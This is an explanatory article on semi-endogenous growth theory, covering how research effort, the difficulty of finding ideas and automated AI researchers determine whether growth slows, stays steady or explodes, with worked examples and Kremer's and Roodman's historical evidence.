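# AI as accumulable research labor in idea-based growth models

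## Why does growth depend on the number of people in idea-based models?

In idea-based growth models, living standards rise over the long run because people discover new ideas, such as designs, methods and software. Economists use these models to explain why income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and to ask whether that can last. In one branch, semi-endogenous growth theory, research sustains growth only while the amount of research keeps rising, which in the long run depends on the number of people. AI has entered the subject because, if software can do research, an economy could build researchers the way it builds machines.

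### Ideas as a shared input

Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use of them interferes with another's. A firm must buy a million computers to give one to each of a million workers. Ideas are nonrival, so many people can use the same one at once. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, contrasts the computers with the code for a spreadsheet program, which somebody writes once and a million workers can then use.

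Nonrivalry changes how production scales. A company that wants to double its output can build a second, identical factory with as many workers and machines as the first, and run it from the existing blueprint. Doubling the rival inputs is enough to double output, so doubling them and also improving the blueprint more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. The simplest production function with the property is

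Y = A × L_Y

where Y is output, A is the stock of ideas and L_Y is the number of people who make goods. If a fixed share s of the population L does research and everyone else makes goods, output per person is

Y / L = A × (1 − s)

Output per person depends on the total stock of ideas, regardless of how many people share it. Machines have to be divided among workers, so spreading the same number over twice as many workers leaves each with half as many.

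A larger population can support more researchers, who find more ideas, which raise everybody's income. Jones (1998) observed in *Growth* that a change in population size in these models generally affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income. Which one it affects depends on how research effort turns into ideas.

### From Romer's equation to Jones's

Paul Romer's model of 1990, which later earned him a Nobel Prize, made population size matter for the growth rate. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, restate its central equation, which in the notation used here is

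dA/dt = δ R A

R is the amount of research effort (Romer counted the human capital employed in research) and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δR. A constant number of researchers then produces constant growth forever, because each works from an ever larger stock of ideas and finds new ones in proportion to it. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate for good, so a permanent research subsidy would raise growth permanently. Romer considered the possibility that a larger stock of ideas makes discovery harder, but saw no sign of it in recent history.

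The trouble was that researcher numbers had risen a great deal and growth had not. Jones (2002) reports that the share of US workers engaged in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three quarters of one percent. On Romer's equation growth should have at least tripled too. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the historical record of the industrialized economies contradicts this "scale effect", and proposed a modified equation. In its general form it reads

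dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

This is the idea production function, and most of the debate over AI and growth is about its two exponents. The duplication parameter λ measures how much faster ideas arrive when research effort increases at a given moment. It is below 1 when researchers working in parallel repeat each other's work. The difficulty parameter β measures how much past discoveries make further proportional gains harder. Romer's equation is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0.

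Older papers write φ for 1−β. When β is between 0 and 1, φ is positive, and existing ideas still help researchers find new ones, but less than Romer assumed. When β is above 1, φ is negative, and each discovery makes even the next absolute gain harder to get.

### The long-run growth rate

Dividing the idea production function by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

More research effort pushes this rate up, and a larger stock of ideas pulls it down. On a balanced growth path, where every quantity grows at a constant rate, g does not change, so the two forces have to cancel. If research effort grows at the rate n, then R^λ grows at λn. The stock of ideas grows at g, so A^β grows at βg. For g to stay constant these must be equal:

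λn = βg, and therefore g = (λ/β) n = r n

The economy also converges to this rate on its own. When ideas grow faster than rn, A^β grows faster than R^λ and idea growth slows. The reverse happens when ideas grow more slowly.

The return to research, r = λ/β, is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r = 0.32 and research effort grows at 1% a year, long-run growth is 0.32 × 1% = 0.32% a year. Income per person then doubles in about 217 years, compared with 35 years at the familiar 2% growth rate.

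Neither δ nor the research share s appears in the formula. A country that permanently doubles the share of its people in research grows faster for a while, and with r = 0.32 its stock of ideas ends up about 25% larger than it would otherwise be, but its growth rate gradually returns to rn. Economists call this a level effect. The return can take centuries when β is small. Jones calculates that an economy whose ideas grow at 2% a year, against a long-run rate of 1%, would take 14 years to close half of the gap if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2.

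The n in the formula is also roughly the growth of research effort across all the countries that advance technology, rather than any single country's population growth. Luxembourg, for example, benefits from ideas that people find elsewhere.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

The size of β has to be estimated from data, and in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tried to measure it in as many settings as they could. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of effective researchers working on it. They counted effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers, which puts laboratory equipment and salaries into one unit and gives less talented researchers less weight. If Romer's equation were right, research productivity would stay constant.

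Research productivity fell nearly everywhere. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017, working paper) measured progress by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional capital and labor cannot explain. They found that research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. The fall comes mostly from the rise in effort, since total factor productivity growth declined by less than half. At this pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

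Computer chips show the same pattern in a single technology. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 (Moore's Law), a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Research effort at Intel, Samsung, Texas Instruments and the other firms in the sample rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. The rise in research effort ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how broadly semiconductor research spending is counted.

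With λ set to 1, research productivity equals δA^(−β), so it falls by β percent for every one percent that technology advances. Dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology advances therefore gives β. For chips that is roughly 7 divided by 35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while technology advanced by about 1.5%, and the working paper estimates β at 3.4, which Jones later rounds to 3. The value r = 0.32 in the example above corresponds to a β of about 3.1, and the chip estimate to an r of 5. Each doubling of chip research thus produced around five doublings of chip density, whereas each doubling of economy-wide research produced about a third of a doubling of productivity. Chip research productivity fell quickly despite its low β because firms increased their research so fast.

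Estimates of β vary for other technologies and for firms. Bloom and colleagues report values between 3.7 and 7.2 for corn, soybeans and wheat, and around 1 to 2 for samples of publicly traded firms. Cotton is an exception, since its research productivity rose on one of the two measures. With λ at 0.75, aggregate research productivity still falls by 4.1% a year, compared with 5.3% in the baseline.

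Some economists had defended the assumption of constant research productivity by supposing that a growing economy spreads its researchers over more and more products, so that effort per product stays flat. The crop, chip and firm data are evidence against this, because research productivity fell within individual product lines and in more than 85% of the firms.

Fort and colleagues raise a different objection. Bloom's method infers the flow of ideas from productivity growth, so anything else that slows that growth, such as regulation or weaker competition, looks like ideas getting harder to find. They measured ideas directly by linking US patents to Census records covering every private firm with employees. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. The increase in a firm's patents associated with a 1% increase in its research spending also rose, from 0.26%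 to 0.48%. Growth in a firm's patents predicted growth in its sales per worker about as well at the end of the period as at the start, but factors common to all firms slowed growth after 2002.

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are only a subset of ideas, and suggest that the common drag may partly reflect weaker spillovers from one firm's ideas to another's productivity. If so, a given amount of research still produces less economic growth than it used to, which is what β measures at the aggregate level. If the drag comes from regulation or market structure instead, the estimates near 3 overstate how quickly discovery itself gets harder, and r for the whole economy is higher than 0.32.

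### Machines, people and the limits of reallocation

Growth at rn would be no great constraint if an economy could raise n whenever it liked. With machines it more or less can. In the standard model that Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, set out, an economy saves a fixed fraction of its output as new capital. The new capital raises output, and a fraction of the larger output becomes capital in turn. An input of this kind is accumulable: its stock rises because output, or success in research, goes back into making more of it. (Capital cannot sustain growth by itself while people remain essential, because each further machine per worker adds less, and growth in output per person slows to zero.)

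Population can grow exponentially because people reproduce in proportion to their number. But higher output no longer leads to more people. Women in high-income countries have about 1.7 children on average, below the slightly more than two needed to keep a population stable. The model takes the population growth rate, n, as given.

Some research inputs can already be accumulated, since output can be spent on laboratories and instruments. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) model this by allocating a fixed share of savings to research. On the balanced growth path, population growth still determines how fast knowledge and output grow, while the savings rate and the research share affect only their levels. But if existing knowledge makes discovery hard enough and old knowledge also goes out of date, the economy may never settle on that path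 and can swing between periods of high and low innovation. The paper presents the parameter values that produce the more complex swings as a theoretical stress test, not as a description of real economies.

Better schooling can substitute for more researchers, but only up to a point. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, twenty years make a researcher much more productive than an unskilled worker, but the gains end once everyone has had twenty years. For researcher quality to grow permanently, a student whose parents had twice the human capital would have to learn twice as much per hour in school. Robert Lucas's 1988 growth model assumes this, but Jones finds essentially no evidence for it.

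Schooling and reallocation can raise growth for several decades, and they did in the United States. Jones divides the roughly 2% annual growth in US income per person since 1950 as follows.

| Source | Percentage points a year | Why it cannot rise forever |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | Lifetimes are finite |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot pass 100% |
| Better allocation of workers and capital | 0.3 | Gains end when no misallocation remains |
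| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | The share cannot pass 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Continues while population grows |

The schooling figure comes from educational attainment rising by slightly under a year per decade, with each year raising productivity by 5% to 7%. Employment rose from about 55% to 62% of the population as more women took paid jobs. After subtracting the contributions of schooling and employment, 1.3 points remain for total factor productivity. Jones attributes 0.3 of them to better allocation, drawing on research into declining discrimination against women and Black Americans, and the remaining point to new ideas. He then assumes a return to research of one third and a labor force growing at 1% a year, so population growth contributes a third of a point and the rising research share contributes the rest.

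Even in a theory where all growth eventually comes from population, population growth accounts for less than a fifth of the growth Americans have experienced. Once the other sources run out, growth falls to about 0.3% a year.

Jones calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the split between the last two rows is its weakest part, because he assumes the return to research instead of estimating it. He cites migration studies that found higher values. Peters obtained 0.89 from the settlement of East Germans in West Germany after the Second World War, and Arkolakis, Lee and Peters found 0.7 to 1.3 from European immigration to the United States. A value of 0.89 would raise long-run growth to about 0.9% a year, still less than half of 2%. Jones suspects that these estimates are too high because they count activity that moved from one region to another.

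Some of these sources have already weakened. Educational attainment has leveled off for recent generations. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, but nobody knows how much Chinese research in those years produced new ideas and how much was catching up with existing ones.

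The share of people doing research could rise a great deal before reaching its limit. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work as full-time researchers or the equivalent. Jones estimates that tripling their number would eventually raise income by 44%, and that multiplying it by seven would raise it by 91%. If half of either gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Many more women could also become inventors, since they made up less than 12% of US inventors in 2016. These gains are large, but they are level effects, so they would not permanently raise the growth rate.

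### When population stops growing

If the number of researchers stays constant, n is zero and so is the long-run growth rate. Income keeps rising, but more and more slowly. For example, if β = 3.1, λ = 1 and ideas initially grow at 1% a year, then after a century their growth rate has dropped to about 0.24% and the stock of ideas has grown by 58%.

A shrinking population does worse. When the number of researchers falls at a steady rate η, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling, which Jones derives as

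A_max = A₀ × (1 + βg₀ / (λη))^(1/β)

with A₀ the present stock and g₀ its present growth rate. With the same numbers and researchers declining by 1% a year, the ceiling is again 58% above today's stock. The match has a simple cause: a workforce that shrinks by 1% a year does as much research in all of future time as a constant one does in a hundred years. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" outcome, in which living standards stagnate while the population vanishes. For an individual family the difference between 2.2 children and 1.9 is slight, yet averaged over everyone it separates unlimited growth in the model from none. Romer's equation offers no way out either. With β = 0 and the same rate of decline, ideas stop at about 2.7 times their present stock.

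## What changes when better software supplies more researchers?

In each of those cases, the number of researchers depends on births, and finding more ideas does not increase births. The number of AI researchers an organization can run depends on how much computing it has and how efficiently its software uses that computing. Because research can improve the software, AI research labor is an accumulable input, and the idea production function behaves very differently.

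### Why better software adds researchers

A human scientist with a sharper microscope or a faster statistics package gets more done in a day. The idea production function already accounts for this in the term A^(1−β), which covers all the ways existing knowledge helps or hinders the next discovery. But these tools do not add scientists or make a scientist's brain run faster.

An AI researcher consists of a trained model, which is a file of numbers, and the chips that run it. The file is nonrival, like a spreadsheet program. Copying it costs almost nothing, so only the chips have to be divided up. Suppose a data center can run 1,000 AI researchers at once. An algorithm that halves the computing needed for an hour of research work would let the same chips run 2,000. If the price of chips halves instead, a laboratory with a fixed budget can also double its number of AI researchers by buying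 twice as many chips.

Research labor is therefore the product of two things:

R = C × A

C is the amount of computing that runs AI researchers, and A is now software efficiency, the AI work obtained from each unit of computing. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calls the product of A and C "effective compute" and compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds the same step in work by Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999, who modeled AI systems speeding up the improvement of computer chips.

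The workforce could be very large from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) estimates its size from the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models process. OpenAI has enough computing to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems match expert researchers, cost no more to run than present ones, and use all of OpenAI's computing, leaving none for its customers.

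R = C × A holds most directly for gains in inference efficiency, which reduce the computing needed to run a finished model. Researchers also improve training efficiency, which reduces the computing needed to produce a model of a given ability. With a fixed stock of chips, better training gives a more capable model rather than more copies. Chan and colleagues reach the same equation for training efficiency by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Tadepalli instead adds a parameter, η, for the percentage by which efficiency in running models rises when the underlying technology improves by 1%. The return to research in the feedback loop is then λη/β, so if η is one half, the return is half what the simple version implies. This equation does not address the harder question of whether more copies can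 make up for lower quality.

### The threshold at r = 1

To see what software can do alone, suppose that AI performs all research tasks and that C stays fixed. The second assumption is reasonable over a few years, because developers can put better software to work almost immediately, while new chips need factories that take years to build. Replacing R with C × A in the idea production function gives

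dA/dt = δ (C A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

g = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With a constant human workforce the exponent on A was −β, so growth always slowed. Now A also raises the number of researchers, which adds λ to the exponent. A 1% improvement in software changes the flow of new ideas by 1−β percent through existing knowledge and by a further λ percent through the larger workforce. There are three possible outcomes:

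- If r is below 1 (λ is smaller than β), growth slows as software improves. Software still improves without limit, but at a falling percentage rate.
- If r equals 1 (λ equals β), growth continues at a constant rate.
- If r is above 1 (λ is larger than β), each improvement raises the growth rate, and growth is explosive.

It is easiest to see why r matters when λ = 1, meaning no research effort is duplicated. Suppose r is 1.2, and the total research ever done on AI software doubles. Software efficiency and the AI workforce then both grow by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3. Doubling the total again takes twice as much research, but 2.3 times as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 13% less time. If r is 0.8, the workforce grows by a factor of only 1.74, and the next doubling takes 15% longer. The same arithmetic works when λ is below 1 if research is counted net of duplicated effort.

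A return to research above 1 does not cause an explosion unless the technology also supplies the researchers. Bloom and colleagues' data on computer chips imply a return, r, of about 5, far above the threshold, yet chip density grew at a steady 35% a year for decades because people did the research, and denser chips did not produce more engineers. Full automation links the size of the research workforce to the technology. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that other links also count toward the threshold, as when several fields of research improve one another or higher output pays for more research.

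Papers use the letter r for different quantities. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt, 1+λ−β. His threshold is also 1, since 1+λ−β is above 1 exactly when the return to research, λ/β, is above 1, but the two values usually differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the return to research is 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.1.

### A worked example

Suppose that software efficiency is tripling every year at the moment when AI takes over all the research. In continuous time that is a growth rate g₀ of ln 3, or about 1.10 a year. Setting A to 1 at the start and solving the equation gives

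A(t) = [1 − (λ−β) g₀ t]^(−1/(λ−β))

when λ and β differ. The table shows how many times better the software is after one, five and ten years. In the first row a constant number of people do the research. In the others AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips.

| Who does the research | λ | β | r | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human staff | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 8.8 | 19 |
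| AI | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 55 | 660 |
| AI | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 | 243 | 59,049 |
| AI | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2,900 | Infinite after 9.1 years |
| AI | 1 | 0.833 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 2.7 million | Infinite after 5.5 years |

With r at 0.8, automation does not produce accelerating growth, but software still improves about 660-fold in ten years, compared with about 19-fold when the staff is human and does not grow. By the tenth year, progress has slowed in both cases, with AI researchers improving software by about 50% a year and the human staff by about 13%. If software had kept tripling every year, it would have improved 59,049-fold.

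The bottom two rows have the same return to research and diverge at different times. When r is above 1, the model reaches infinity after

t* = 1 / ((λ−β) g₀)

years. This depends on the difference between λ and β, which is 0.1 in one row and 0.167 in the other, while r depends on their ratio. Doubling both parameters leaves r unchanged and halves the time. So r determines whether growth explodes, and λ and β separately determine when.

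A historical record of steady growth is not enough to date an explosion, because it reveals only the ratio r = λ/β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this ratio by dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research effort. Someone who knew that r was exactly 1.2 could still be wrong about the date by years.

The AI rows would also be hard to tell apart after one year, when they range only from 2.8 to 3.4. Uncertainty about measuring software progress could easily hide a spread that small. After five years, the rows differ by a factor of about 50,000.

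An infinite value at a finite date sounds paradoxical, but it follows from doublings that keep getting shorter. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the first doubling takes about 7.3 months and every later one takes 93% as long as the one before. An endless series of such doublings adds up to 9.1 years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. Chan and colleagues do a similar calculation with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half, and the whole series ends after about 19 months. (A λ above 1 means that researchers working in parallel help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli and Ord both rule this out and limit λ to 1.)

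The table assumes that automation leaves the pace of research unchanged at first, which is unlikely if millions of AI researchers join a few thousand people. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, separates the initial speed-up from any later acceleration. Both matter in the equation. With λ = 0.6, a one-time tenfold increase in research labor multiplies the growth rate by about 4. In the explosive case with the same λ, that increase cuts the time to divergence from 9.1 years to 2.3.

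The same jump with r at 0.8 never leads to an explosion, and growth slows from the first day. But growth takes about four and a half years to fall back to its pre-automation rate, and by then software is 10,000 times better, compared with about 150 times if tripling had continued. After ten years it is about 720,000 times better. So for the first decade, the size of the initial jump can matter more than whether r is above or below the threshold. The jump may be smaller if experiments need computing power that the extra researchers do not have.

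### Growth just below the threshold

Companies do keep buying chips, so a fixed C is a way of isolating the software loop and not a description of the industry. Suppose that computing for AI researchers grows at a constant rate n and that r is below 1. Research labor, C × A, then grows at n + g. On a balanced growth path λ(n + g) must equal βg, which gives

g = r n / (1 − r)

The corresponding rate was rn with human researchers whose number grows at rate n. The extra factor of 1/(1−r) comes from the feedback. One percent more computing leads to r percent better software, which supplies r percent more research labor, which leads to a further r² percent improvement in software, and so on. The total improvement is r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1−r) percent, as long as r is below 1.

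| r | Human researchers growing at n | AI researchers on computing growing at n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5n | n |
| 0.8 | 0.8n | 4n |
| 0.9 | 0.9n | 9n |
| 0.95 | 0.95n | 19n |

A small error in r barely affects the forecast in the middle column. In the right-hand column, raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles long-run growth, and raising it to 1.05 removes the balanced path. Any forecast that uses an r near 1 is similarly sensitive, and in the model there is no sharp practical difference between an r slightly below 1 and one slightly above it.

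The economy also takes time to reach these rates. In the model, as growth nears its balanced rate, the remaining gap shrinks at a rate of λn. If computing grows by 10% a year and λ is 0.6, closing half of the gap takes about 12 years. In an economy that starts well below its balanced rate, growth therefore rises for many years, which an observer could mistake for an explosion even though r is below 1 and the rise will eventually stop.

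When r is exactly 1 and computing is fixed, software efficiency grows at a constant rate. If computing instead grows at rate n, the growth rate of software efficiency itself grows at rate λn forever. Software efficiency then rises faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date.

### Automation, acceleration and singularity

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known early argument that machines able to do research would set off runaway progress. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

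Good's premises imply that machines can do the research, but not that the research gets faster. For that, each improvement must also add enough research ability to offset the greater difficulty of finding the next one. In the model used here, this means r > 1. If r is 0.8, each generation of machines designs a better one indefinitely, but progress keeps slowing. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection and add that the loop may also hit a bottleneck in some input that AI does not supply.

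How much the gap weakens Good's argument depends on what he meant by an explosion. If he meant that machines would far exceed people, growth that slows over time could be enough, since software still improves 660-fold in a decade in the example where r is 0.8. If he meant growth that keeps accelerating, his "unquestionably" is too strong.

Cunningham and colleagues propose separate terms for ideas that Good's argument ran together:

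- *R&D automatability* means that AI can make technological improvements on its own that are at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people, because of regulation or because they adopt AI slowly.
- *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in inputs from outside the loop, such as human labor and training compute.
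- *Intelligence explosion* means that AI capabilities reach infinity in finite time. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

In the worked example with r at 0.8, research is fully automated but growth does not accelerate. If growth speeds up because companies buy more chips, the acceleration is not self-sustaining, since it would stop if the purchases stopped. Whether self-sustaining acceleration can begin while people still do some of the research depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks.

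Other authors define an intelligence explosion differently. Chan and colleagues use the term for AI speeding up its own progress so much that years of advances take months or less. Because this definition is about speed, a large enough initial jump could satisfy it for a while even with r below 1. Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as acceleration that continues indefinitely with computing and human labor fixed. In his model, this condition and the singularity always occur together.

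When dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, any exponent above 1 gives both faster-than-exponential growth and a singularity. Ord shows that other equations give the first without the second. If dA/dt equals A × log A, for example, growth speeds up forever but A is finite at every date. This equation could hold if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from each other. Ord admits that this case is narrow, and that a little duplication or difficulty would undo it. He thinks another reason to expect acceleration without a singularity is much more important.

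### How long each round takes

The differential equation assumes that better software immediately adds to research labor. But AI systems have to design an improvement, test it, and often train a new model before the improvement can speed up further research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so a singularity is impossible however large the improvements are.

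In Solomonoff's model, AI researchers do all the work of improving the chips they run on. Each doubling of chip speed halves the time needed for the next, so if the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months and so on, and the whole infinite series takes four years. This result depends entirely on the time per cycle shrinking toward zero. Ord proves that if it shrinks fast enough, even a constant improvement per cycle gives a singularity.

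In Ord's examples, actual cycles range from decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology, to months for better training methods, to seconds for changes to the software around a model. The fastest cycles improve only a small part of the system, and he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower cycles also advance. Training runs at the leading companies can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers could shorten them with more efficient training, or keep improving an existing model instead of starting again, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

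If cycles have a minimum length and each one improves software by a constant percentage, growth speeds up as cycles shorten, then settles at a fast but constant rate once they reach the minimum. Growth would still be hard to keep up with, even without a singularity. With a fixed cycle time, an equation that would otherwise give a singularity can still produce doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself rises exponentially.

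Software quality also has limits. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually because computation has physical limits, and Forethought describes any period of acceleration as one part of an S-shaped curve. Some parts of a system can reach their limits early. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that run calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of the chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. AI that is good at this kind of work and poor at the rest would produce a growth spurt that ends when the other parts limit overall progress.

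Ord suspects that nobody working on these models expects intelligence or efficiency to actually become infinite. A singularity marks a date by which factors outside the model must have become dominant. The model can still be useful before then, just as an exponential growth model can be useful for a population that has not yet filled its habitat.

The meaning of an infinite A also depends on what A measures. If A were the average time an AI system works before making a mistake, it would become infinite when the system stopped making mistakes on the tasks in question. That is possible in principle, and the percentage of correct answers would then reach 100. The choice of scale also affects whether progress appears to accelerate. Ord notes that progress in computer chess looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard scale for ranking players, and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed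 opponent. Software efficiency avoids part of this ambiguity because doubling it means that the same chips can do twice as much research work.

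## What happened when human numbers grew with output?

Before the nineteenth century, a better plow or a new crop fed more people, and some of those people found further improvements. Human labor was therefore an accumulable input, as AI labor would be in the software loop. This makes the preindustrial past the nearest thing to a historical test of the theory, although the evidence for most of that period is poor.

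### Kremer's model

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gives the standard account. It combines Thomas Malthus's claim that the available technology limits population with Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon's later argument that a larger population contains more potential inventors.

Kremer's economy produces output from technology A, population L and a fixed amount of land. With land set equal to 1, output is

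Y = A L^α

where α is below 1 because extra people on the same land each add less. Income per person, A / L^(1−α), rises when technology improves and falls when numbers increase. Kremer assumes that population grows whenever income is above some level ȳ and shrinks whenever it is below. Population therefore settles at

L = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

The exponent 1−α is land's share of output, and Kremer calls one third a generous estimate of it. If the share is one third, doubling technology eventually multiplies population by eight, and income per person ends up where it started.

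For the link from people to technology, the simplest version assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Technology then grows at the rate δL, which is Romer's equation with the whole population in place of researchers. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of L = δL / (1−α)

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Mathematically, population becomes infinite at a finite date, as software efficiency does when r is above 1.

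Acceleration does not require Romer's optimism about ideas. Kremer also tries the general idea production function, and population growth is then proportional to L raised to the power λ − β(1−α). That power is positive when

r > 1 − α

so growth accelerates if the return to research is larger than land's share of output. For software alone the threshold was r = 1. It is lower here because one doubling of technology supports several doublings of population, while one doubling of software efficiency supplies only one doubling of AI researchers on the same chips.

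The return of 0.32 estimated for the modern US economy is just below a land share of one third. If the model includes capital, which also grows with output, land's share could be nearer 0.1, well below 0.32. Acceleration in the preindustrial world is therefore possible in the model but not guaranteed.

### A million years of population estimates

Because ideas cross borders, Kremer tested the model on the world as a whole, and on regions that had no contact with each other.

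Michael Kremer assembled estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Population growth averaged less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. It reached 2% in the 1960s. When he regressed the growth rate on population, each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of extra annual growth. Population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave longer periods more weight.

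At that ratio, the population takes about 95 years to grow from one billion to two, and about 48 to grow from two billion to four. In Kremer's data, the actual times were roughly 110 and 43 years. He found a similar relationship using only the data after 200 BC, and in three other published population series. When he estimated the power of L instead of assuming it was 1, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4, so strict proportionality is a reasonable summary.

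Kremer also combined this finding with modern growth rates to calculate both exponents of the idea production function. His numbers imply λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, or a return to research of 2, about six times the later estimate of 0.32. His figure is higher because he attributed productivity growth of 2% a year entirely to population growth of 1% a year. Jones instead attributes most of modern idea growth to a rising share of people in research, leaving much less to attribute to population growth.

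### Regions that the sea cut off

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster. Kremer compared the regions as they were around 1500, just after Columbus's voyage restored contact.

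| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | Under 0.01 | 0 |

The larger a region's land area, the more advanced its technology. The Americas had agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and fire-making, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect on technology, the chance of the five regions falling into this order would be 1 in 120, or 1 in 24 without Flinders Island.

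Those odds apply only if every other influence is unrelated to land area. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that Eurasia also seems to have had a better supply of plants and animals to domesticate, which by itself could explain why Australia did not develop farming first.

Kremer's model also predicts the ranking of regions by population density better than it predicts the densities themselves. It matches the Old World's density only if population affects growth about six times as strongly as in his world regression. Even then, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometer for the Americas, against an estimated 0.36. Kremer suggests that the estimates of early population may be too low, or that his simplest research equation may be wrong.

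### Roodman's projection

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied a similar idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He writes that someone judging from present conditions could reasonably expect growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less. He wanted to know what one would expect from the long historical series alone.

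In Roodman's equation, the economy's growth rate is sY^B plus random shocks, where Y is output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential on average. If B is above zero, growth accelerates and, without shocks, output reaches infinity in finite time. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. The shocks carry forward, so a plague or a lucky invention changes the economy's later path.

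Roodman described the results in an essay for Open Philanthropy, the funder he did the work for. He simulated 10,000 histories beginning in 10,000 BC, and actual world product stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. In a smaller set of twenty runs, one economy exploded by 3000 BC and others still had not by AD 5000. For simulations starting from 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years on either side. The chance that a path never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

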